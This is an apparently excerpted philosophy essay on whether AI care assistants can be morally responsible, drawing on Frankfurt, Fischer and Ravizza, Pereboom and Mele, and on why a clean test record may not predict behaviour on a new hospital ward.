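The nurse's colleagues would not excuse him when they learned that his concern was false, and would probably blame him more. If he is responsible, it is because of what he understood when he took the money, not because of his convincing manner. Likewise, giving the assistant a sadder voice would not make it responsible for a fatal dose. The voice might comfort the patient's family when the assistant apologised, but the comfort might not last if someone asked whether the assistant felt sorry.

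## Control over one's conduct and where it came from

A nurse is not to blame for giving a fatal dose after a colleague has secretly drugged her coffee. In theories of human responsibility, blame already depends partly on what produced the behaviour, and in some it also depends on how the person came to be the way they are.

### Frankfurt's case

For a long time almost nobody denied that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that this principle is false. He starts with Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones then does it. Frankfurt thinks Jones is not responsible for the act if the threat terrified him so much that he forgot his decision and acted from fear alone. But if Jones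 acted on his decision, uninfluenced by the threat, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without it, even if the threat would have made him do the same thing had he decided differently.

Someone might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt describes another case, in which a man called Black wants Jones to perform some action but would rather not reveal himself. Black watches Jones and will intervene, using a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against the action. (Perhaps Black can tell because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other.) Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because Black played no part in what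 happened.

If Black had intervened, Jones would have done the same thing without being responsible for it. Similarly, suppose a hospital adds a filter to a care assistant that runs on a language model. The filter is a separate program that acts only when the model is about to hand over a dangerous dose, and it replaces the model's answer with a polite refusal. On most nights the model refuses without help, but on one night the filter replaces its answer. The patients read the same words each time. If the model can deserve credit for refusing, it deserves none for the night when the filter produced the refusal.

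Frankfurt's critics point out that Black needs some warning sign, such as the twitch, and that Jones could have produced a different sign, so he had a slight alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers that the mere possibility of an involuntary blush or a furrowed brow is too slight to give anyone control over an act. He also reports that William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace complain that he has simply declared which alternatives count. The dispute matters less for the assistant than for the debate about free will. Even if Jones always keeps some slight alternative, he is responsible when he acts for his own reasons and not when he acts under Black's potion. Someone who saw only the act couldn't tell which had happened.

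### Reasons-responsiveness and ownership

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of the control that Jones has when Black leaves him alone. They call it "guidance control". In the definitions that Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, take from the pair's 1998 book, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" here is the kind of process that actually led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if it meets two conditions:

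1. It is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral. There are possible situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations also form an understandable pattern.
2. It is at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral. In at least one possible situation there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.

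Todd and Tognazzini use a concert ticket to explain the demand for a pattern in the reasons a person recognises. Suppose you buy a ticket for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognised the price as a good reason not to buy it, which is some evidence that you are receptive to reasons. But if you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a good reason too, and could not explain why, something would be badly wrong with your grasp of prices.

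The condition on reactivity is much easier to meet. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them, so it has to react in only one situation. Many commentators reject this claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory can do without it.

Fischer argues that what Jones would do in other situations only helps to describe the mechanism that actually operated, and so does not bring back the alternatives that Frankfurt tried to do without. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though nothing can break it while it stays there. Likewise, Jones's deliberation can be responsive to reasons even though Black would prevent him from acting on some of them.

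The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer says that people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually during a moral education. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. So on this account, responsibility depends partly on the agent's history and partly on how the agent sees itself.

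### Varying the reasons on the ward

Both the nurse and the assistant refused to give the second dose. Testing them for receptivity requires situations in which there is sufficient reason to give it. For example, the chart might show that the first tablet fell on the floor and nobody replaced it, or the patient might be dying and have agreed with his doctor that his comfort now matters more than the risk from an extra dose. The second case matters because the dying man's wishes are a moral reason, and an agent that recognised only medical or financial reasons would fail the first condition.

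The tester would also look for a pattern in the assistant's answers. If the assistant judges a new dose safe after six hours but not after seven, its receptivity is as odd as the concertgoer's. An assistant that reacts only to the word "again" would do worse, because nothing in the chart could change its answer.

Reactivity needs a separate test. The nurse might see that the dose is due and withhold it anyway because the patient has been rude to her. She can still be weakly reactive, and so responsible for withholding it, provided that in some other situation she would have handed it over because it was due. The assistant might likewise write that the dose is due but withhold it because its training discouraged it from handing out drugs. One case in which it gave a dose because it was due would be enough to make it weakly reactive.

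These definitions don't mention neurons, feelings or human deliberation, so a machine could satisfy them with a mechanism quite unlike the nurse's. However, the tester can't tell from behaviour alone whether it does. Ned Block's lookup table could give the right answer on every chart, but most people would deny that it recognised any reasons. The tester must also hold the mechanism fixed. If the filter produced the refusal, the tester needs to check how the filter, rather than the language model, responds to a new chart.

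Todd and Tognazzini argue that an agent can pass the tests and still not be responsible for a particular act. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but for some reason he can't recognise yours. If this pattern is regular enough, the account makes him responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen what was wrong with it. If it isn't, he also isn't responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, although he knows that her pain matters.

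Todd and Tognazzini can change the example so that Tony is blind to all pain but sees every other kind of reason. This meets the objection, which they find plausible, that nobody who understands pain could be blind to one person's. They favour asking whether the agent could recognise the reason that was actually present. This would be a sensible precaution with the assistant, whose blind spots may not resemble a person's. It might respond properly to pain in a thousand test cases but overlook it in a patient who jokes about how much he hurts. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, its general record could make it responsible for neglecting him, but on the amended account it would not be responsible.

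Ownership is harder to test because it requires belief, and the assistant can easily write that it takes full responsibility for a mistake without believing it. Fischer's account also has the odd consequence that a company could stop its assistant from being responsible just by training it never to regard itself as a fair target for blame. A selfish man who had never come to see himself as open to blame would escape responsibility in the same way, which seems too lenient.

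### Agents whom someone else set up

An agent might meet all these conditions because another person arranged that it would. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses this possibility in an argument about a man called Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum's reasoning is responsive to reasons in each of four cases:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic and ensures that he decides to kill White.
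2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would later reason this way.
3. Plum's community trained him to be egoistic, because it values that trait.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum, but determinism is true, which means that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything he does. They have made him an egoist.

Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible when the scientists press the button. He also thinks no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. It can hardly matter, for instance, whether the scientists act just before the murder or decades earlier. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last case either, and that neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

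Alfred Mele's "zygote argument" has a similar aim. A goddess called Diana creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, and she arranges the atoms so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, controls himself well, deliberates reliably and judges for himself that the act is best. The argument then runs:

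1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic world, Ernie is not responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference between how his zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote does in a deterministic world.
3. So determinism rules out responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, rejects it by telling the story in another order. Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him by accident when their contraception fails. That obviously doesn't excuse an act he performs at thirty. It would make no difference if they had wanted a child, or even if they had conceived him at that exact moment so that he would perform that act. Fischer sees no reason why replacing the couple with the goddess Diana should matter. He concludes that the argument ends in a stalemate, because people who start with Diana and people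 who start with John and Mary reach opposite verdicts about Ernie.

Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer excuses Plum when the scientists press the button, because the mechanism is then not Plum's own, but holds him responsible when they only programmed him at the start of his life. Others accept that Ernie is not responsible but reject Mele's second premise, because they think Diana's successful plan makes Ernie importantly different from people whom nobody designed.

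The choice between these replies matters a great deal for machines. The care assistant's makers set it up much as the scientists set up Plum at the start of his life. But if Pereboom's whole argument succeeds, the nurse is not responsible either, at least in a deterministic world. Someone who wants to excuse the assistant and still blame the nurse has to accept that design excuses an agent but argue that an ordinary human history does not.

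### Arguments from design

Deborah Johnson traces a computer's conduct to its designers. She argues that they built their intentions into how it works, so what it does remains part of human conduct even when nobody is operating it. This is a good reason to hold designers responsible, but it doesn't follow that the machine isn't responsible too. If an experienced colleague taught the nurse to ignore patients' charts, and the nurse knew better, both could be fully to blame for an overdose. So this argument too depends on Johnson's claim that machines have no beliefs or desires of their own.

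In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Patrick Hew tries to give a precise test of moral agency. He starts with a mousetrap, which nobody would praise or blame because humans supplied all its rules. Hew then asks what supplied any given system's rules, what supplied the rules of those suppliers, and so on. If every such chain reaches humans outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent and those humans hold all the responsibility for it.

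Hew thinks that every foreseeable machine fails this test, including machines that learn. A learning program changes how it responds to its surroundings, but it does so by a fixed procedure that a human wrote. He allows that a neural network might pass if its parts supplied rules to one another, but not if humans determined its connections by training it. Adding machines to the chain doesn't help. If a machine built a machine that built a mousetrap, the people who started the process would still be responsible for the mousetrap. A machine could pass only if the chain looped back, so that some part of the machine helped to rewrite its own rules.

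The nurse's parents and teachers presumably supplied many of her rules. Hew answers that an adult "in her right mind" is always among the suppliers of her own rules. But he includes this clause to make the test agree with the ordinary view that adults can be moral agents, and he gives no separate argument for it. The clause is plausible because the nurse can examine a rule her teachers gave her and replace it with a better one. If this ability is what exempts her, we should ask whether the assistant has it too, and who first supplied the assistant's rules matters much less. Hew could object that the assistant would revise its rules by a fixed procedure, but the nurse never rewrote the basic ways her brain learns either.

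In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä explain more fully why origins matter. They notice that critics of machine responsibility usually pick some capacity that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to add it to the next model. So they suppose the engineers succeed, and imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. They argue that this robot still might not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

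Their main example, from Mele, concerns two philosophers. Ann happily works twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly has her brainwashed. Beth now has Ann's values, enjoys the long days, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though they now think and act alike in every relevant way. If he is right, no test of their present reasoning could reveal which of them is autonomous.

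Mele explains the difference by saying that someone compelled Beth to have her new values. On his account, a value or desire is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot must have at least one such desire. Even a robot that learns needs a goal before it will do anything, including learn, and its makers have to provide that goal. Everything it learns afterwards depends on a desire it did not choose and cannot give up.

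This description fits some machines better than others. The makers of a language model choose what to reward in training, but the resulting model may not desire the reward. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that the finished assistant has a compelled desire, and cannot infer this from how it was trained. They might have a better case if its makers fix its settings before release. A patient could then persuade the assistant in one conversation that it has been too strict about painkillers, and it would be as strict as before in the next. By contrast, they describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist.

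Even for Beth, it's unclear how much the brainwashing excuses her. It would be unfair to blame her for neglecting her friends in favour of her work, so she is not accountable for that. But she is now industrious, and her long hours express what she cares about. Having one's values engineered may therefore reduce accountability more than attributability.

### What could make human upbringing different

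The obvious reply is that people don't choose their genes, parents or schools. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, points out that nobody controls the formation of their own zygote, and argues that this undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this reply and say that the important question is what kind of outside influence made an agent what it is, not whether any did. But they also follow Mele in saying that compulsion need not come from another agent. Evolution gave the nurse an aversion to pain that she did not choose and probably can't get rid of, so they need to explain why this doesn't undermine her responsibility.

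Makers' intentions alone can't be the explanation, because parents have intentions too, sometimes very detailed ones, and a man whose parents raised him to be a doctor is still responsible for how he treats his patients. Diana differs from most parents because her plan is certain to work. Precision seems to matter, since the more exactly someone fixes an agent's later choices, the more those choices look like the planner's. But by that measure, many learning machines are closer to children than to Ernie, because their makers can't foresee most of what they will do.

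An engineer who programs the assistant to refuse any dose within four hours of the last one has already decided what will happen to tonight's patient. If the engineer instead trains it by rewarding good answers in thousands of other cases, she has not considered this patient and may not know what rule the assistant has learned, if any. This makes it harder to say that she made tonight's decision. It doesn't show that the assistant made it freely, since a badly built machine can also surprise its makers. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible even though his community trained rather than programmed him.

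A more promising difference is whether the influence works through the agent's own judgement. The dean bypassed Beth's judgement and gave her no reasons to weigh. When the nurse's teachers told her why repeated doses are dangerous, she could ask questions and disagree. Training usually changes a model without offering it anything it could reject. The contrast isn't perfect, because a newborn has no judgement to bypass, and parents shape small children with smiles and scolding long before they give reasons. But a good upbringing gradually lets the child decide which parts of it to keep.

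Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, describes how a self might over time become a cause of its own character, although nothing can cause its own existence. People begin life with desires they did not choose. They act, remember some results as good and others as bad, and these memories influence what they choose next. Søvik thinks a robot that learned from its actions, kept the memories and used them in later choices could form a self by the same process, even without consciousness.

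Two of Søvik's other views limit what this shows. He thinks free will requires that the future is not already settled, so a determinist can't simply adopt his account. He also rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. He thinks we hold others responsible in order to improve their behaviour by influencing their deliberation, so a robot qualifies as responsible if praise and blame can change its conduct through its reasoning. He suggests giving it rules under which human praise counts as good for it and blame as bad. Hakli and Mäkelä would presumably regard these rules as compelled desires.

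On Søvik's account, an assistant that forgot every patient by morning would have little chance to shape its own character. One that remembered its mistakes for years, and changed because of them, would have a history somewhat like the nurse's. Its makers would still have chosen its starting point, but its later character would depend more and more on what it had done.

### Organisations

Companies, like intelligent machines, are artificial agents that people set up for a purpose, and many philosophers think companies can be responsible for what they do. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses them to test the argument from design. A company that dumps chemical waste in a river can consider its options, choose between them, pursue aims, and know what harm it will cause. An intelligent machine seems able to do the same. So if companies are responsible,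 it seems such machines should be too.

Courtenage thinks the parallel between people and machines fails because machines are designed. He compares design to secretly planting beliefs and desires in someone, who then acts on them without feeling constrained. Designers give a machine its goal and its ways of choosing, because otherwise they couldn't rely on it to do the job. If covert manipulation excuses a person, he argues, design permanently excuses a machine. Letting the machine change its own code wouldn't change this, because it would evaluate each change by the standards it started with.

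This would excuse companies too, since their founders give them goals and procedures. Courtenage makes an exception for them because they are made up of people. Board members bring values that the founders did not design, and can use them to rewrite the company's policies. A machine may have human users and supervisors, but they are not parts of it.

The exception is open to question. If the company owes its freedom entirely to its members, it is unclear why it is responsible in addition to them. Hakli and Mäkelä deny that groups are responsible in their own right, because the members create the group to serve their purposes and remain in control of its actions. But if the company can be responsible because its procedures produce decisions that no member would have made alone, having human parts seems less important. A language model also gets values from outside its design, through the writings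 of millions of people, though its makers choose the writings and adjust the result.

Courtenage suggests that a robot might be free enough to be responsible if its design were weak enough. For example, its designers might give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and let it work out how. He does not say how weak the design would have to be, and admits that the dividing line is unclear. A general-purpose language model is presumably closer to that line than a program that sorts photographs of faces, but nobody can say which side it falls on until the line is defined.

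### Free will as a matter of function

Other writers set origins aside and ask what an agent can do now. The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models already have "functional" free will. This requires an agent to have goals, face real alternatives and control its actions by its intentions. Martela thinks we should credit an agent with all three if we can't otherwise explain and predict what it does. His examples include Voyager, a program that sets itself tasks in the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary assassin drone. He does not claim that such agents are conscious or that their intentions are exempt from physical causation, and he treats free will as only one requirement for responsibility.

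Martela assumes that the best explanation of behaviour settles whether an agent has free will in the relevant sense. Courtenage objects to this kind of approach because covert manipulation doesn't show in behaviour. We would explain Beth's long days by her goals and choices, just as we explain Ann's, so both would have free will by Martela's test. Anyone who agrees with Mele about Beth will want to know more before holding her, or Voyager, responsible.

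*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, November 2026) applies Fischer and Ravizza's vocabulary to language models. Sekatskaya argues that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for humans and machines alike. An agent has it if, in at least some other situation, its mechanism could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. She thinks current models arguably show some of it already. For example, their makers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict when someone asks for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel. No exact rule settles what to say, so the model has to weigh the considerations.

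Her argument relies on functionalism about the mind, which lets her credit machines with beliefs and desires, and on compatibilism, the view that free action is possible even if determinism is true. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept everything she says about how the models behave and still deny that they are free.

Weak responsiveness is also less than Fischer and Ravizza came to require. *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, describes it as only a first approximation and goes on to develop the moderate version. An agent that would recognise one bizarre reason and ignore all others could be weakly responsive, but few people would hold it responsible. A language model's advice about the novel suggests that the model recognises a wider range of reasons. To meet the moderate standard, it would have to recognise them in an understandable pattern, with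 moral reasons among them, and the mechanism would have to be its own.

Sekatskaya calls current models "emergent agents" and does not say that weak responsiveness makes them free. She reserves free agency for future systems that can start actions by themselves, remain psychologically continuous over time and keep a stable "personality frame" of values and higher-order goals. She thinks such a system could change freely if the changes came from within and fitted the frame. It could then develop independently of its programmers, but her account leaves open where the frame came from. After the brainwashing, Beth might spend twenty years refining her approach to philosophy, always in line with the values the dean had chosen. Sekatskaya would need to explain whether those years had made the values Beth's own. The same problem would arise for an assistant that had spent as long building on its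 training.

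## Why past good behaviour may not carry over to new situations

A hospital may not care whether an assistant's values are its own, as long as the assistant keeps refusing harmful doses. Suppose it has done this for a year on one ward without a mistake, and the hospital now wants to use it on another. Its record doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way there, because two different processes can produce the same behaviour in every case observed so far and different behaviour in the next.

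David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that even if bread has always nourished us, it doesn't follow logically that the next loaf will. This general problem of induction applies to the nurse as much as to the assistant, so it can't be a reason to trust one more than the other. The predictive objection is narrower, because it applies only where people know little about the process that produced a good record.

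### Two assistants with nearly the same record

Suppose a hospital tests two assistants on requests for painkillers, all of which would be dangerous to grant. The first assistant refuses requests because the dose would cause harm. The second refuses requests that contain the word "again", which happens to appear in 99.9% of the requests in the test. The first makes no mistakes, and the second wrongly grants about one request in a thousand.

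The hospital then moves both assistants to a ward where relatives often ask on a patient's behalf. The relatives may not know about an earlier dose, and only 60% of the dangerous requests contain the word. The harm-sensitive assistant still makes no mistakes. The word-sensitive assistant now hands over the drug in 40% of dangerous cases, a four-hundredfold increase in its failure rate, although the assistant itself has not changed.

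Real models can depend on cues in a similar way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) found that the rate of harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when models had to infer a person's demographic identity instead of reading it from a label.

### How much a clean record shows

Even a longer test might not let the hospital catch the word-sensitive assistant. If an assistant's failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 90% for 100 requests and 37% for 1,000.

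The same formula gives a limit on what a perfect record can establish. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after *n* successes, set the chance of a perfect record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* requests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because an assistant with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of handling them all without a failure.

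| Dangerous requests in the test | Chance that the word-sensitive assistant makes no mistake | Highest plausible failure rate after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.03% |

To show that an assistant fails less than once in a million dangerous requests, the hospital would need about three million independent requests without a failure. A thousand rewordings of one request count as far fewer than a thousand trials, since an assistant that gets the first one right may get them all right for the same reason. The assistant on the new ward must also be the one the hospital tested, with the same settings. In the experiments in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, changing the temperature alone shifted how often a model broke the rules by up to 48 percentage points.

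Most importantly, the bound holds only for cases drawn from the same mix as the test. Suppose the word-sensitive assistant is lucky and handles 1,000 requests from the old ward without a mistake. The hospital concludes that the assistant's failure rate on such requests is below 0.3%. This is correct, because the actual rate is 0.1%, but the rate on the new ward is still 40%. A longer test of the same kind would make the estimate for the old ward more precise, but it would not measure the rate on the new one.

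Choosing test cases carefully helps much more than adding more of them. Ten dangerous requests without the word "again" would expose the word-sensitive assistant, because it would grant all ten. But the tester would first have to suspect that the word matters. The assistant might instead be reacting to the time of night or the length of the message, and a tester who varied only the wording would miss this.

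*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* says testers should check whether an agent's verdicts stay the same when only morally irrelevant features of a situation change, and respond when relevant ones do. If the verdicts fail this test, the agent's observed behaviour may not represent what it does elsewhere. Testers can never try every irrelevant change, so these tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges.

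### Why people seem easier to predict

A new nurse passes some exams, works under supervision for a while, and is then alone at night with patients who could die if she made a mistake. No hospital puts her through three million trials first. If it is reasonable to trust her after so little testing, the hospital must be relying on something besides her record.

Suppose the hospital thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be harm-sensitive or word-sensitive, and the assistant then handles 1,000 requests without a mistake. A harm-sensitive assistant was certain to do this, and a word-sensitive one had a 37% chance, so there is still a 27% chance that the assistant is word-sensitive. On the ward where relatives make the requests, a word-sensitive assistant fails in 40% of dangerous cases, so the hospital should expect the new assistant to fail in about 11% of them (40% of 27%), despite its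 perfect record.

The hospital would start from a very different figure for the nurse, because perhaps one nurse in a million, if that, would refuse a dangerous dose only if they heard a certain word. Even before she had treated anyone, the hospital could almost ignore the possibility that she was one of them.

The low starting figure comes from what people know about other people. The nurse has a human brain and has been ill and in pain herself. She learned what "again" means during a childhood much like the ward manager's, and he can get a fair idea of what she would see as dangerous by asking what he would. This is all evidence about her inner process that doesn't depend on her record on the ward.

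It is only evidence, however, and a hospital could get evidence about a machine in other ways. Engineers may be able to trace what drives its refusals. They can also give a thousand copies of the assistant the same request with one detail changed each time. What they learn applies to every copy in use. Nobody could test a nurse this way, because the nurse would remember the earlier requests and get tired.

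### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

Likeness to other people may also be a worse guide to good behaviour than it seems. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and another religious official walk past a wounded man on the road, and an outsider stops to help him. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged a version of this with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to give a short talk in a nearby building, either on the parable or on suitable jobs for seminary students. An assistant told some students they were late, others to go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man whom the researchers had instructed to slump in a doorway, cough twice and groan.

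Of the 40 students, 16 helped the man in some way, if only by telling somebody about him. Among students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. Of the students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. On several occasions, a student on his way to talk about the parable stepped over the man.

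Only ten students were late, and just one of them (10%) helped. With groups this small, the lack of a significant effect of topic is weak evidence that the topic made no difference, and the gap of 24 percentage points between the two topics might well be real. The personality tests measured different ways of being religious, which did not predict who would help. A test of compassion might have predicted this better.

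Some philosophers have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from this experiment and others like it. Sreenivasan (2013) names Gilbert Harman and John Doris as the main philosophical "situationists", who argue that traditional theories of virtue do not fit the psychological evidence. Croom (2014) reports that Harman wanted people to "abandon all talk of virtue and character". In Upton's version of the view, a person's situation, or what she takes it to be, predicts her behaviour better than any character traits she seems to have.

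*A plague on both your houses*, an essay that faults both the critics and the defenders of virtue theory, reports that much of the research behind their controversy has failed to replicate. This is a reason to be cautious about how strongly small changes in a situation affect people, though it doesn't show that they have no effect.

Other replies accept the experiments but dispute what follows from them. According to *Experiments in Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees that people lack traits that show in every situation. But he thinks virtue ethics doesn't need such traits, because moments of compassion and honesty make our lives better even without them. That may rescue virtue ethics, but it does little to help a hospital predict what a nurse will do on a bad night.

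More usefully for prediction, Montmarquet argues in *Moral Character and Social Science Research* that character also helps to explain which situations people let themselves get into. His example is a neighbour who gets into debt by spending money on several mistresses. Montmarquet admits that he might behave more like this man in the same position, but his character is part of the reason he isn't in it. Likewise, a conscientious nurse may be as careless as anyone when rushed, but arrive early so that she seldom has to rush. The care assistant has no such protection if other people decide which wards it works on and how many patients it has.

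A hospital that takes the seminary experiment seriously should stop assuming that kind people will be kind under pressure. It has also learned that hurrying nurses is dangerous. But to apply a result about 40 seminary students to nurses, it has to assume that hurry affects both groups in much the same way because they share a human nature. Nobody could sensibly infer from the experiment how a language model behaves when it is short of time.

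The students' failures were also fairly easy to understand. After the experiment, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but many had apparently not realised this as they passed him. Others seemed anxious afterwards, and had probably decided not to stop because the researchers were waiting for them. Darley and Batson thought that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain this. We can often anticipate such failures because we have had similar ones ourselves. We would find it much harder to anticipate an assistant handing over a fatal dose because somebody's daughter had asked for it in different words.

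### Moral performance and moral competence

People don't share a biology with models, so they need other evidence about what produces a model's good behaviour. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, Joshua May and their co-authors set out a programme for collecting it in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason. The harm-sensitive and word-sensitive assistants performed almost equally well in the hospital's test, but only the harm-sensitive one was morally competent.

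May and his co-authors wrote, in a passage quoted by UAB Reporter, that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The cue example suggests why. The word "again" is more common on one ward than on another, but a dangerous dose is dangerous on both, so an assistant that responds to the danger can do so on either. Competence could therefore matter even to a hospital that did not care whether the assistant deserved credit.

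Competence still doesn't guarantee good performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces these terms to Noam Chomsky's work on language, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is their use of it. A fluent speaker can garble a sentence when tired, and the seminary students presumably knew that one should help a sick man. The paper adds that people often attribute a human's good performance to underlying competence, but that good answers from a language model don't show that it has the same competence.

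Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing language models for moral competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a good answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked it out or reproduced something from its training. The second, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations, some moral and some not, can bear on the same decision. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The third is that moral standards vary between cultures and professions, and people all over the world use the same models.

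Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to make an imitation fail. In one of their cases, described in *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would raise the child as its father but would also be its half-brother. This resembles incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the usual objections may not apply. A model that condemned it simply as incest would probably be reacting to that resemblance.

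Approving of the arrangement wouldn't show that a model was competent, because it might be following another shallow pattern, such as accepting anything consenting adults do in a fertility clinic. A model could also condemn the arrangement for a good reason, such as the pressure on a son to accept his father's offer, so testers have to look at what its verdict depends on. The case will probably become less useful with time, because later models may learn from articles about it, and testers will have to keep inventing new ones.

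Confirmatory tests look for positive signs of competence. For example, testers could ask a model to apply medical ethics in one case and military rules of engagement in another, and check that its reasoning changes appropriately. They could also vary details within one case, some morally relevant and others not. On the ward, they might change the time of the last dose, the patient's weight, his name and the day of the week. The assistant's answer should depend on the time of the last dose and perhaps the weight, but not on the name or the day.

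Another approach, which *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes as a way of acting on Haas and colleagues' programme, is to question a model about its argument. The paper assumes that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when someone challenges particular steps of that reasoning. This is doubtful for a system that has learned from millions of human arguments, including replies to common objections. The word-sensitive assistant might defend its refusal well and still grant a dangerous request that doesn't contain the word.

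These tests don't remove the problem of induction, but they give stronger evidence against the rival explanations than a long run of ordinary cases does. If an assistant's answers vary with the danger across many changes of wording, patient and drug, any cue it is using must also have varied with the danger across those changes. At some point, the simpler explanation is that the assistant is responding to the danger itself.

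### Reliability and responsibility

Bad test results might show that the assistant is unreliable, but they wouldn't by themselves show that it isn't responsible for what it does. A nurse who forgets to check the chart whenever she is tired is unreliable, and her patients can fairly blame her. A nurse who poisons his patients for their money is much more to blame, however consistent he is. Good test results wouldn't show that the assistant is responsible, either. A thermostat that has kept a ward at the right temperature for thirty years is very reliable but deserves no moral credit.

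Some kinds of failure can still be evidence about responsibility. If the assistant's behaviour regularly changes with the wording but stays the same when the reasons change, it probably doesn't recognise those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires such recognition for responsibility.

The poisoner's record looks different. He finds out which drugs are fatal together, gives them only to patients with money, and waits until his colleagues have gone home. He repeatedly does the wrong thing, but his actions depend closely on the facts that make them wrong. A hospital would be right never to trust him with a patient, but it would have no reason to doubt that he can recognise harm.

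A single lapse is weak evidence. The seminary students who were running late missed something they could see once they had time to think. If the assistant hands over a dangerous dose and afterwards admits that this was wrong, the admission counts for less than the students' did, because the assistant may have learned to produce apologies whether or not it understands what went wrong. It would be stronger evidence if the assistant then refused other dangerous requests that had little in common with the first except the danger.

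Success across many varied cases is likewise some evidence that an agent responds to reasons, though it wouldn't satisfy Véliz or Sparrow.

### The option of doing wrong

So far it seems that responsibility and reliability are merely different things, and that engineers might give a machine both. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, argues that there is a conflict between them. He takes up a suggestion by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who also proposed the moral Turing test, that the ultimate aim in building an artificial moral agent should be to make it praiseworthy. His argument goes roughly like this:

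1. An agent is morally praiseworthy only if it follows moral rules because it accepts them as binding. Following them out of fear, or because someone has hard-wired them, is not enough.
2. To accept rules in this way, an agent must be able to reflect on its moral beliefs and revise them.
3. An agent that can do this can also reject the rules.
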